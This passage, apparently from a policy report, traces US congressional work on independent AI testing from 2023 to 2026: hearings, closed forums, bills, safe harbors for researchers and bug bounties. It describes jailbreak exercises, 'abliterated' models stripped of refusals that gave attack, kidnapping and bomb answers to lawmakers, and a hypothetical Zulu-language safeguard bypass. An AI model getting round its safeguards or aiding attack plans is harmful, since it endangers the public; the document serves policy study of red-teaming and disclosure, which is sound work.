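Her main evidence was a contest in which Twitter let the public look for bias in the software that cropped users' photographs. Outsiders found that adding a single dot to a picture could change the crop, and that the software tended to cut out people in camouflage because they blended into the background. She said her team of highly educated specialists would not have thought of either problem.

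These examples support her claim that outsiders notice unexpected faults. They support it less strongly for dangerous capabilities, because anyone can check a photograph but few people can judge whether a chatbot's instructions for making a pathogen would work. Chowdhury also had a stake in the subject because, as she told the committee, she was helping to organize the DEF CON event, and one of its aims was to "grow a new profession" of AI testers.

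She made four recommendations:

- give independent researchers and auditors access to models
- fund red-teaming and "ethical hacking" by outsiders, and protect it in law
- create a technology body without regulatory powers to support existing agencies
- take part in global oversight of AI

On access, she pointed to a European Union law that gives outside researchers access to large online platforms, and to Britain, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed to let the government examine their models. On legal protection, she testified that ethical hackers often report a flaw to the company first and are then threatened with a lawsuit.

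Lofgren connected this to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which can deter outside research. She had once sponsored a bill to protect noncommercial users, which large interests defeated. She asked whether Congress could instead protect noncommercial testers who registered with the government. Chowdhury thought this was a good start, if someone checked that the testers were noncommercial. She opposed broad licensing because it could stop students from experimenting, and suggested requiring licenses only for products that affect many people.

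The five-minute turns for questions left some of Chowdhury's views unclear. Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked whether ethical guidelines should be voluntary, and Chowdhury said yes. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, objected that Congress doesn't do voluntary guidelines. Chowdhury began to explain that high-risk cases were different, but Issa soon moved on to copyright, which took up much of the hearing.

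### The closed Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In the summer of 2023 the group arranged three briefings, including the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. It then held nine AI Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6. After an inaugural session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, AI risks, and national security.

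The senators moderated the forums and invited all their colleagues and relevant staff, but not the public or the press. More than 150 experts took part. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first forum, along with union presidents, civil rights leaders and a few researchers. Chowdhury also attended, as chief executive of Humane Intelligence. Austin Carson of SeedAI, another organizer of the DEF CON event, attended the second.

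Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had helped lead the May hearing, refused to attend the first forum. He complained that the Senate was inviting technology monopolists to advise it while shutting out the public. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also objected to the secrecy.

The sponsors answered that privacy would produce an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom met, and that experts could challenge one another more candidly. They also argued that AI did not fit within any one committee's subject area, and that the forums would add to committee hearings, not replace them. They later published the participants' names and links to their written statements.

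Readers can check part of the objection against the published lists. The table classifies speakers by their listed affiliation, includes Gates as Microsoft's former chief executive, and counts people once for each forum they attended.

| Meeting | Speakers | From companies, investment firms or trade associations |
|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | 3 | 2 |
| House hearing, June 2023 | 5 | 2 |
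| First Insight Forum | 31 | 19 |
| Insight Forum on AI risks | 17 | 7 |
| All nine Insight Forums | 174 | About 75 |

The first forum was weighted toward industry, as the critics said, but across the whole series industry made up about 43 percent of participants, close to its share at the House hearing. A headcount cannot show who influenced the senators most. Companies also did not all want the same thing, as OpenAI and IBM had shown in May.

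The forums' secrecy made a bigger difference. The public transcript of the May hearing shows that IBM opposed a new agency and OpenAI supported one. But the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group summarized each forum in a paragraph that mostly attributes opinions to "some participants". For example, some participants in the forum on high-impact uses suggested testing systems for effects on civil rights and public safety before deployment. The summary doesn't name them or anyone who disagreed.

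### What the Senate roadmap recommended on testing

The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a 31-page roadmap for Senate committees. They encouraged, but did not require, companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed to meet standards written by the industry itself.

They asked committees to support the development of common testing methods, including red-teaming, commercial auditing standards and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. They suggested using federal purchasing to encourage such work and wanted the government to test the AI systems it bought. They also sought funds for testing facilities at NIST and for the new US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to evaluate models.

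The senators asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when the law should require an evaluation before release. They preferred rules based on what a model can do, but accepted indirect measures where tests could not yet establish this. They also wanted any rules to protect companies' proprietary information and allow innovation to continue. They did not recommend a licensing agency or legal protection for outside testers.

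The vagueness partly reflected disagreement. At the forum on AI risks, some participants were very optimistic, while others feared that AI could cause severe harm. They agreed that more research was needed, including standard baselines for assessing risk. By contrast, everyone at the innovation forum agreed on a funding figure. The senators adopted it in the roadmap, calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation. They gave no comparable target or deadline for testing.

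### The House task force

In February 2024 the House's Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and its Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created a task force on AI. Each appointed 12 members from the main committees concerned with AI, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Obernolte chaired the task force, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, as co-chair. They and five other members had questioned witnesses at the House science hearing. Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer, leaders of the AI caucus, were also members.

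The two parties had equal numbers on the task force, so neither could outvote the other, which favored recommendations that both could accept. The members spent almost a year consulting business leaders, officials, technical experts, academics and legal scholars, and worked with the House committees responsible for each subject. Because the task force was not a committee, it could propose legislation but not report a bill to the House.

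The House task force released its report on December 17, 2024. The report is 273 pages long and has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, 2025; CRA, *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*, 2024). CRA, which represents computing researchers, considered the report similar to the Senate roadmap.

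The members found that Congress would need to support AI evaluations and strengthen American work on technical standards, according to ASME's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report*. They presented these measures and research funding as ways to maintain American leadership in AI. They also favored an incremental approach and regulation by the agencies already responsible for each sector. This was much closer to Montgomery's position than to that of Altman and Marcus, who had wanted a licensing agency.

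Lieu called the report a first step and acknowledged that "we don't know what we don't know". The next steps were uncertain. According to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, only a few legislative days remained in the year, and Obernolte could not say what would become of the task force. Republicans were also about to take control of the Senate and the White House while keeping the House. The task force ended with that Congress in January 2025.

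### What became of independent testing before release

The proposal became weaker over the course of the hearings, forums and task force. Marcus would have let outside reviewers hold up a release, and Altman would have required powerful models to pass specified tests. Matheny also wanted testing to be required by law, though not necessarily by outsiders. Chowdhury insisted on outside testers but did not propose that their findings could stop a release. The senators left committees to work out when testing should be compulsory, and the House task force focused on improving the tests.

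There was a practical case for this last approach, because a legal requirement is of little use without reliable tests and people who can run them. But improving the tests does not oblige developers to use them or to delay a release after a bad result.

Voluntary testing is most of what survived. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it tests models by agreement with their developers. The table shows the position in December 2026.

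| Recommendation | Who made it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| An agency to license powerful models | Altman, Marcus | Congress did not create one |
| Compulsory safety tests or review before release | Altman, Marcus, Matheny | No federal law requires this, though members have introduced bills |
| Independent audits | Altman | Not a federal requirement; a version returned in the FRONTIER Act, a later bill |
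| Disclosure and impact assessments for high-risk uses | Montgomery | Congress passed no general law on this |
| Reports of training runs above 10^26 operations | Matheny | President Biden ordered them in 2023; President Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| Safety tests as a condition of federal cloud contracts | Matheny | Congress did not adopt it |
| Model access and legal protection for outside testers | Chowdhury | Members introduced bills in 2024; developers still largely control access |
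| A technology body without regulatory powers | Chowdhury | CAISI does part of this work |
| Global oversight of AI | Chowdhury | Governments hold talks, but no global body can enforce rules on developers |
| A framework for when to require tests before release | Senate working group | Congress has not put one into law |
| Support for evaluations and standards | Senate working group, House task force | The work continues at NIST, of which CAISI is part |

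## Demonstrations and exercises held for lawmakers

At the hearings and forums of 2023, members of Congress mostly heard people describe AI models. Since then, researchers and companies have also let members and their aides use models, watch them work, or act out a crisis involving AI. The hosts chose what to show and held most of these sessions in private.

### Chatbots and security researchers

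On January 10, 2024, about 100 members of Congress, aides and other guests tried out chatbots, including Meta's Llama 2, in a House office building. The hosts were Hackers on the Hill, AI Village and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a group concerned with flaws in AI systems. Sven Cattell of AI Village told Axios that he had "no agenda" beyond getting hackers to talk to Congress, and that the session was mostly conversation and questions.

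Robust Intelligence's *AI Security Insights from Hackers on the Hill* (2024) describes a more competitive event, in which participants tried to force models to give specific, often malicious responses. Robust Intelligence, a security company that helped organize the session, reported that staff were surprised and concerned at how easily people got past the safeguards. It also invited them to try its own filter, AI Firewall, and they watched it block prompts that had already worked against the models. This does not show that the filter would stop new attacks. The company's article praises the conference as free from commercial agendas and ends by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. Neither account names a funder.

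Six experts then discussed how to report AI flaws. They complained that researchers relied on informal channels such as Twitter threads and wanted clear, central guidelines. The next day the company's representative briefed staff of the Senate's homeland security committee. Cattell hoped the event would help Congress and the Biden administration decide what counts as an AI vulnerability and how researchers should report one.

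### Models without safeguards

The House Homeland Security Committee held a more alarming session on April 22, 2026. The presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a University of Nebraska at Omaha research center funded by the Department of Homeland Security. Politico's report, reprinted in the committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), describes a closed-door briefing open to all House members, while NCITE later described a session for the committee's 33 members. The committee called it bipartisan, but every member that Politico and NCITE (2026) name as attending is a Republican.

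The researchers contrasted mainstream chatbots, such as Claude and ChatGPT, with "abliterated" models, which have been modified to no longer refuse dangerous requests. In NCITE's research, users asked one model of each kind to plan an attack on the country's 250th anniversary celebrations in Washington. The mainstream model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

Members then typed their own requests into several American and foreign models, whose names the researchers concealed. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models also answered a question about how to make a nuclear bomb.

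These answers are good evidence that some available models will help with almost anything, but much weaker evidence that the help is useful. A chatbot can write a fluent plan that would fail, and the hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is obtaining the material. The kidnapping advice may have contained little that a search engine could not find. To measure the added danger, researchers could give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then have specialists grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

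The committee invited NCITE back for an all-day exhibition on September 1, 2026, this time for all of Congress, shortly before the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Six researchers and eight students took part, and visitors could move among seven laptop stations. One aide had a model plan a terrorist attack and then asked whether to carry it out, and the response was yes.

Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, had not known about abliterated models, which are open models with their safeguards removed. According to NCITE (2026), there were none in 2023 and there are now more than 5,000. Anyone can download many of them and run them on a personal computer, where neither a developer nor the police can see the prompts. This matters for legislation because even if a developer tests an open model thoroughly before releasing it, someone else may remove its safeguards afterward. Testing the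 finished product would miss this risk unless the testers also examined what the model could do without its safeguards.

### The case for demonstrations, and the objections

Pedro Allende, the under secretary who heads the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate, said at the September event that "seeing is believing." He thought a written briefing could not replace typing in an attack plan and reading the result. His directorate supports NCITE's work, so he was also defending his own program.

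His argument is strongest where lawmakers don't know that something is possible, because a single example can show them that it is, as one did for Bacon. Members can also choose their own prompts, which makes it harder for a host to script the whole session. They can ask the researchers follow-up questions without the five-minute limit of a House hearing.

However, like a red team's single success, a demonstration can prove that a problem exists but usually not how often it occurs. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to only one dangerous prompt in a thousand, a host who has found that prompt can still show it to every visitor. This limitation matters less for abliterated models, because people modify them so that they will comply. Demonstrations of those models don't show whether the answers would work.

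Hosts also tend to show problems that they study or can help solve. Government Executive (2026), citing a committee aide, reported that Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos, the company's model with advanced hacking abilities, live to the Homeland Security Committee in May 2026. Members watched it find and reason through software vulnerabilities. The committee later said that the session had reinforced the urgency of letting federal agencies use advanced American models responsibly. That may be sound policy, but it also serves the interests of Anthropic, which makes such models.

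Advocacy groups use the same method. In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for binding safety rules, brought research teams to a House office building for an exhibition meant to show AI risks (*CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*). Given that purpose, the exhibition probably included few examples of models behaving well.

NCITE and Robust Intelligence both describe shock or concern among their guests. Neither reports surveying the guests' views before the session and again some weeks later, and neither names a bill that resulted from it. The guests' reactions on the day therefore don't show whether the demonstrations had a lasting effect on their views.

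### The war game on AI-enabled cyberattacks

On July 21, 2026, members of the Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China made decisions as the US government in a war game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. General support for CSIS funded the game, according to its *Opening Remarks* (2026). The public could watch the opening statements online, but the game was closed so that members and staff could speak candidly.

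Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names five participants: the Republicans Michael McCaul, Eli Crane and Michael Guest, and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández. They played against Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. American officials could not tell whether an invasion would follow, and Chinese hackers seemed to be preparing attacks on the transportation networks that US forces would need.

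According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were conventional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved information or AI, such as logistics software and attempts to trick an AI system with hidden instructions. A side won a target if it placed at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

The game had three moves:

1. The members spread their defenses widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days.
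2. The members protected the main transportation hubs. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the software and technology companies that connect shippers with the military.
3. The members again defended many targets. Red Kraken went after undefended AI logistics software and corrupted the information that people used to make decisions.

CSIS concluded that China could gain valuable time by combining limited disruption with uncertainty. But the rules favored an attacker that could respond to the defenders' choices. If each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each of the ten targets, an attacker that knew this could put five on each of four targets and win all four. The result illustrates why it is difficult to defend everything, but it is little evidence of how well real ports would withstand an attack. CSIS does not explain how it converted tokens into days of disruption.

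US intelligence agencies had assessed earlier in the year that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, so the scenario wasn't a forecast either. The game also couldn't measure China's progress in AI, because CSIS had designed it assuming that China already had abilities like those of Mythos. McCaul said at the event that China was three to five months behind the United States. Three days later, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), he said that China was "no longer months behind us".

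The exercise also raised practical questions for McCaul. He was unsure whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of agents that simulate an adversary, and he wanted to explore including cyber weapons in military sales to allies. CSIS recommended a lasting renewal of the law on sharing information about cyber threats and more money for state and local defenses. It also asked Congress to fund more games with AI agents and to test draft bills in them, working with think tanks "like CSIS". An AI opponent that adapts could well expose a weakness in a bill. But lawmakers would need evidence that it behaves like the country it represents before they relied on it, and one afternoon's game could not provide that evidence.

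### Training for congressional staff

Aides do much of the work of drafting bills, and several universities train them in AI. In 2024, Johns Hopkins University planned a session in Washington for about 50 aides, and Princeton University held others, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). Stanford University's longer, three-day boot camp drew 24 aides in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost equally between the parties, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024).

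Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 24 participants in the program for August 10–12, 2026. Eleven worked for Democratic members, ten for Republican members or party groups, and three for committees. The participants included Will Burns, who had helped write the House AI task force's report and was working on bills for a national AI framework, and Daniel Park, who handled AI for Senator Josh Hawley.

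Stanford pays for participants' flights, lodging and meals. A travel form from the Clerk of the House (2023) lists costs of about $1,618 for one traveler that year. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for most of the 2023 boot camp, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, which is a weak source because it is an automated summary of a news report. According to the same summary, Stanford's AI institute said its policy division took no corporate money.

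Most of the 2026 program consisted of lectures and panels on subjects from computer chips to health care and energy. The session on reducing risk lasted an hour, and its description focuses on driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft. Another hour covered governance, with speakers including Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The 2023 boot camp included a simulated national security crisis, but the 2026 agenda has no such exercise and no session for testing models. Aides could therefore learn about a broad range of subjects and meet researchers they might call later, but they would have had little practice in judging safety claims.

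Industry had a prominent place on the agenda. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was due to speak at the main dinner, and John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, at the closing event. The university has interests too, and argues in its welcome note that American leadership in AI depends on sustained investment in academic research.

Some training comes from industry groups that lobby on AI bills. In May 2026, a nonprofit arm of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days. The aides, who included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, met executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*).

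Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill that would require outside safety audits of large developers and bar new state AI rules for three years. The trade association, which wanted Congress to override state laws, praised it. The trip gave companies extended access to influential staff just as Congress was about to debate the subject. The timing doesn't show that the trip changed the draft, because most of such a long text must have been written beforehand.

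Such travel had been growing. LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024) counted 24 trips that listed AI as a purpose in 2022, about 80 in 2023 and 89 in roughly the first half of 2024. Under House rules, a sponsor that employs a registered federal lobbyist can pay only for a trip to a one-day event, unless the sponsor is a university, according to the travel form from the Clerk of the House (2025).

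### The Oversight roundtable

Members can also question experts informally without a demonstration. On April 16, 2026, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". They opened it to the public and streamed it online, although *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, makes it sound private.

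*Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, 2026) lists guests including executives from the tractor maker John Deere and the manufacturer Divergent Technologies, a manufacturing lobbyist, a university's chief AI officer and two policy experts. None came from a company that builds frontier models. The two Republican chairs framed the discussion around economic growth and American "dominance", and Burlison asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms.

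Other members raised different subjects, including federal workers' use of chatbots, fake pornography, energy use and the war with Iran. Several worried about Mythos, which Anthropic had recently announced. Crane, who would join the war game three months later, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he urged the government to fund safety research seriously because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

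The open format let members voice fears outside the chairs' agenda. But it also made the discussion less focused, and nobody from Anthropic was on the announced panel to answer questions about Mythos. The subcommittees could have called a formal hearing and, if necessary, subpoenaed the company. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, welcomed AI's potential to cure diseases but told the group he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits in time.

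## The 2024 bills on outside testing and the protection of outside researchers

While the Senate working group and the House task force collected opinions, other members of Congress drafted bills to support outside testing without requiring it. The *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have produced guidelines for evaluators, and the *TEST AI Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would have set up federal test facilities. The *Secure A.I. Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have created a research center and a public database of AI incidents. The *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) dealt only with reports of weaknesses and incidents.

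All four bills had sponsors from both parties and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. None singled out frontier models.

| Bill | Who would test | Access to models | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| VET AI Act | Companies themselves, or qualified evaluators with no ties to them | Whatever the company chose to give, with NIST recommending a minimum | A Senate committee approved it in July 2024; its sponsors reintroduced it in July 2025 |
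| TEST AI Act | NIST and the Department of Energy, working with companies and universities | Mainly systems that federal agencies used or were considering | A Senate committee approved a narrower version in July 2024; sponsors introduced a new version in May 2025 |
| Secure AI Act | Company and university researchers, at a National Security Agency facility | Commercial models, if the vendor agreed | It lapsed after its introduction in May 2024 |
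| AI incident-reporting bill | Nobody; NIST would study how to collect reports | None | A House committee approved it in September 2024, and a broader successor in June 2026 |

### Who counts as an independent evaluator

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the VET AI Act. It would have given NIST a year to write voluntary guidelines for "assurance", which covers both tests and audits. An evaluator might check a developer's claims about a system, look for serious vulnerabilities in it, or examine how the developer tests it and manages its risks.

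Under the VET AI Act, external assurance had to come from a "nonaffiliated third party". This evaluator could share no owner or employee with the company it evaluated, and had to show financial independence and expertise in privacy, security and AI risk management. These conditions would exclude most of the students and conference visitors who tested chatbots at DEF CON in 2023. It is less clear whether they would exclude a firm that depends on developers' fees, because the bill did not define financial independence. The bill also used the phrase "independent evaluation" for a company's assessment of its own system, if staff could report their findings without a conflict of interest.

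NIST would have recommended when to evaluate a system, what information and technical resources the evaluator needed, and how to disclose the results or correct a problem. Companies could have ignored these recommendations without breaking any rule, so most decisions would have stayed with them. Sen. Shelley Moore Capito's office presented this as a strength, saying voluntary guidelines would "only help the development of systems that choose to adopt them".

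Starting with guidelines was also practical, because nobody knew whether enough capable evaluators existed. The bill ordered the Commerce Department to study evaluators' staff, tools and computing resources. Even if every office had met its deadline, that study and a separate report on evaluators' qualifications could have arrived as late as 27 months after the bill became law.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (VET AI) Act*. Its amendments moved the question of qualifications from NIST's guidelines to an advisory committee of up to 20 people, including developers, evaluators, unions and civil rights groups. The amendments also removed harmful effects on society from the list of problems that a company's internal evaluators should look for, but kept them on the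 list for outside evaluators.

The *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) closely follows the amended text. LegiScan's record of the new bill, *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists no action after referral to committee.

### Federal testbeds and access for researchers

Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the TEST AI Act in October 2023. As introduced, the bill would have had NIST and the Department of Energy build testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous tests that others can repeat, to examine how AI systems fail and how people could misuse them. The two agencies would have assessed the risks of misuse every year, and their work would have supported federal oversight of commercial AI.

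The committee replaced this text with a pilot program that would end after seven years. The new version defined red-teaming as "structured adversarial testing efforts". But it dropped the references to overseeing commercial AI and focused on systems for the government's own use. Neither version required a company to hand over a model. The rewritten TEST AI Act also contained long provisions on screening foreign visitors to national laboratories, which have little to do with testing AI.

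The third version, the *TEST AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), doesn't mention red-teaming. It would use testbeds to develop standard measurements of qualities such as reliability, security and bias. Agencies need such standards to compare products, but the standards cannot replace a red team's search for unfamiliar weaknesses. LegiList's *TEST AI Act of 2025* page shows no progress beyond referral to committee.

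The Secure AI Act offered outside researchers more. Its sponsors, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, to open an AI security center within 90 days. Researchers from universities and companies could have used the center's testbed at a subsidized price and examined commercial models in a secure environment. The agency could have used contracts to encourage vendors to supply those models.

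However, each vendor could refuse. The Secure AI Act also allowed limits on what researchers published where necessary to protect classified information or a vendor's proprietary information. It did not specify whether proof that a model was unsafe could count as proprietary.

The bill's definition of an AI "security incident" was also awkward for outside testers. It included any event that raised the risk of a third party extracting information about a system's behavior, which is what independent evaluators do. The bill attached no penalty to such an incident, but its wording did not clearly distinguish research from attacks.

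AGORA's *Secure A.I. Act*, an entry in a catalog of AI laws and policies, classes the 2024 bill as defunct.

### The legal risks for uninvited testers

Developers supplied models for DEF CON participants to attack, but people who try the same thing from home usually don't have permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), published in March 2024 by 23 researchers, described the risks these people run. It found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited many common testing methods, including jailbreaks. These terms, which deter criminals, also apply to well-meaning researchers.

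The most likely penalty is losing an account. The researchers knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. To protect the people involved, they described only one case in any detail. In that case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator imitated copyrighted pictures. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account.

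Longpre and colleagues also reported that researchers had changed their behavior. Some chose less sensitive problems or shared findings only with people they knew. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account that a company could close. This evidence came from informal conversations with people who had done such research, so it cannot show how many others had given up. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

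Lawsuits are a more remote risk but could cost far more. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that Zoe Lofgren raised at the 2023 House hearing, allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorization. How it applies to attacks on AI models is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. In February 2024 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss part of the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

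Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to charge people under the anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. But this policy does not stop companies from suing researchers. It also defines the research in terms of security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous medical advice.

### One researcher, with and without a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access. Suppose a university researcher notices that a chatbot refuses English requests for malicious software but answers the same requests in Zulu. To find out how often this happens, she sends 300 requests in Zulu, and the chatbot answers 240 of them.

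Without a safe harbor, her careful testing makes her look more suspicious. The company's monitoring software flags the 300 requests as an attack, and the company closes her account without explanation. She can no longer repeat the test or finish an unrelated project that used the same account. The company pays for reports of stolen passwords but not of jailbreaks. Her university's lawyer warns that reporting the flaw would mean admitting in writing that she broke the terms of service. She mentions the flaw to a few colleagues but publishes nothing, and anyone else who tries Zulu can still use it.

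Longpre and colleagues drafted commitments that would change each step. The researcher would first read the company's rules and test only the systems they covered. If the company still suspended her account, she could appeal, and the company would have to restore her access once it was clear she had acted in good faith. She would report the flaw promptly and keep any dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would promise not to sue her under either law. If somebody else sued her, the company would make it known that her research was legitimate. She could then publish her results, and other developers could check their own models for the same weakness.

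These commitments would not oblige the company to fix the flaw. They also could not protect a tester from prosecution, because a company can waive only its own claims. Someone testing an image generator, for example, might produce pictures that are illegal to create for any purpose. The researchers therefore recommended that governments issue guidelines on such tests and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbor, which might require a statute.

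### The security objection

Companies have reason to worry that attackers would pose as researchers. An exemption from normal monitoring would be valuable to someone who really wanted malicious software, and companies would have to spend money distinguishing attackers from researchers.

Under the legal half of the proposal, protection would depend on what a person had done, which a court could examine afterward. Someone who used the software to attack a hospital, or who ignored the disclosure rules, could not claim it. Companies would keep their duty to prevent misuse. The main dispute is over who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in their existing safe harbors for security research, so researchers depended on the judgment of a company their findings might embarrass.

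Protecting accounts is harder, because a later review cannot undo a dangerous answer. Longpre and colleagues offered two options. In the first, universities or nonprofits would approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of that access. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on data about Meta's users. In the second, companies would keep control of access but explain their decisions and allow appeals, ideally to independent reviewers.

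Advance approval handles the security problem better, but it could recreate the favoritism that the researchers complained about. If a company picked only a few friendly universities, its critics would still lack access. Volunteers with no institution might also struggle to qualify, though the 2023 event set out to recruit them. Appeals would be open to more people, but only after a suspension had interrupted their work.

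An early draft of the proposal prompted OpenAI to extend its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the authors still found the safe harbor's scope ambiguous.

### Bug bounties for AI

A bug bounty gives researchers a place to send reports, rules to follow and a reason to tell the company first. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had such programs by March 2024. However, Longpre and colleagues found that the legal protection these programs offered mostly covered conventional security problems, such as break-ins to user accounts, although OpenAI had expanded its protection further. Jailbreaks, hate speech and misinformation generally weren't covered, so a researcher who reported that a chatbot had helped to make a weapon could be left unprotected.

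AI flaws are also harder to price than ordinary software bugs, because the same prompt may not cause the same failure twice. Small payments for single jailbreaks can attract too many submissions, as happened at DEF CON in 2024. A bounty that pays only for evidence of a recurring failure requires more work from the researcher and whoever checks the report. None of the four bills would have created a bounty or paid for reports.

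### Where reports would go

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs to know whom to tell, especially when it affects several companies. Experts discussed this at a February 2024 workshop that included staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), their suggestions included a dedicated, properly funded disclosure process at each company. They also suggested an organization for AI modeled on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which handles reports of computer security problems.

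Two of the 2024 bills moved in this direction. The Secure AI Act would have required NIST to adapt the National Vulnerability Database, its public catalog of software weaknesses, to AI. It would also have given NIST a year to open a public database of AI incidents. Companies, academics and civil society groups could have reported incidents voluntarily, and NIST would have decided which were serious enough to include. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, and Don Beyer introduced the House version. In the announcement from Ross's office, Beyer argued that incident reports would help developers fix weaknesses quickly.

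Ross and Beyer then joined Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force, on the more cautious incident-reporting bill. It kept the update to the vulnerability database, if Congress provided the money. It required NIST to bring interested groups together to consider whether tracking incidents would be useful and worth the cost, rather than ordering an incident database. NIST would have had three years to report back, and the bill gave it no new enforcement power. The House Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote five days after its introduction, as CyberScoop reported.

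Ross and Beyer proposed another bill in June 2026 with Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) goes further than the 2024 House bill. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (U.S. Congress, 2026), Ross's rewrite of the text, would require NIST to set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. A university or research institution could run it.

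The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy can be explicit or implicit, and the flaw need not involve malicious intent or cause harm. A researcher could therefore report a problem before it injured anyone, without having to prove that the company had violated a written policy.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. It was one of ten AI bills before the committee that day, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026). Members also added support for independent AI testing and evaluation to another of the ten, a bill on training people to build and assess trustworthy AI.

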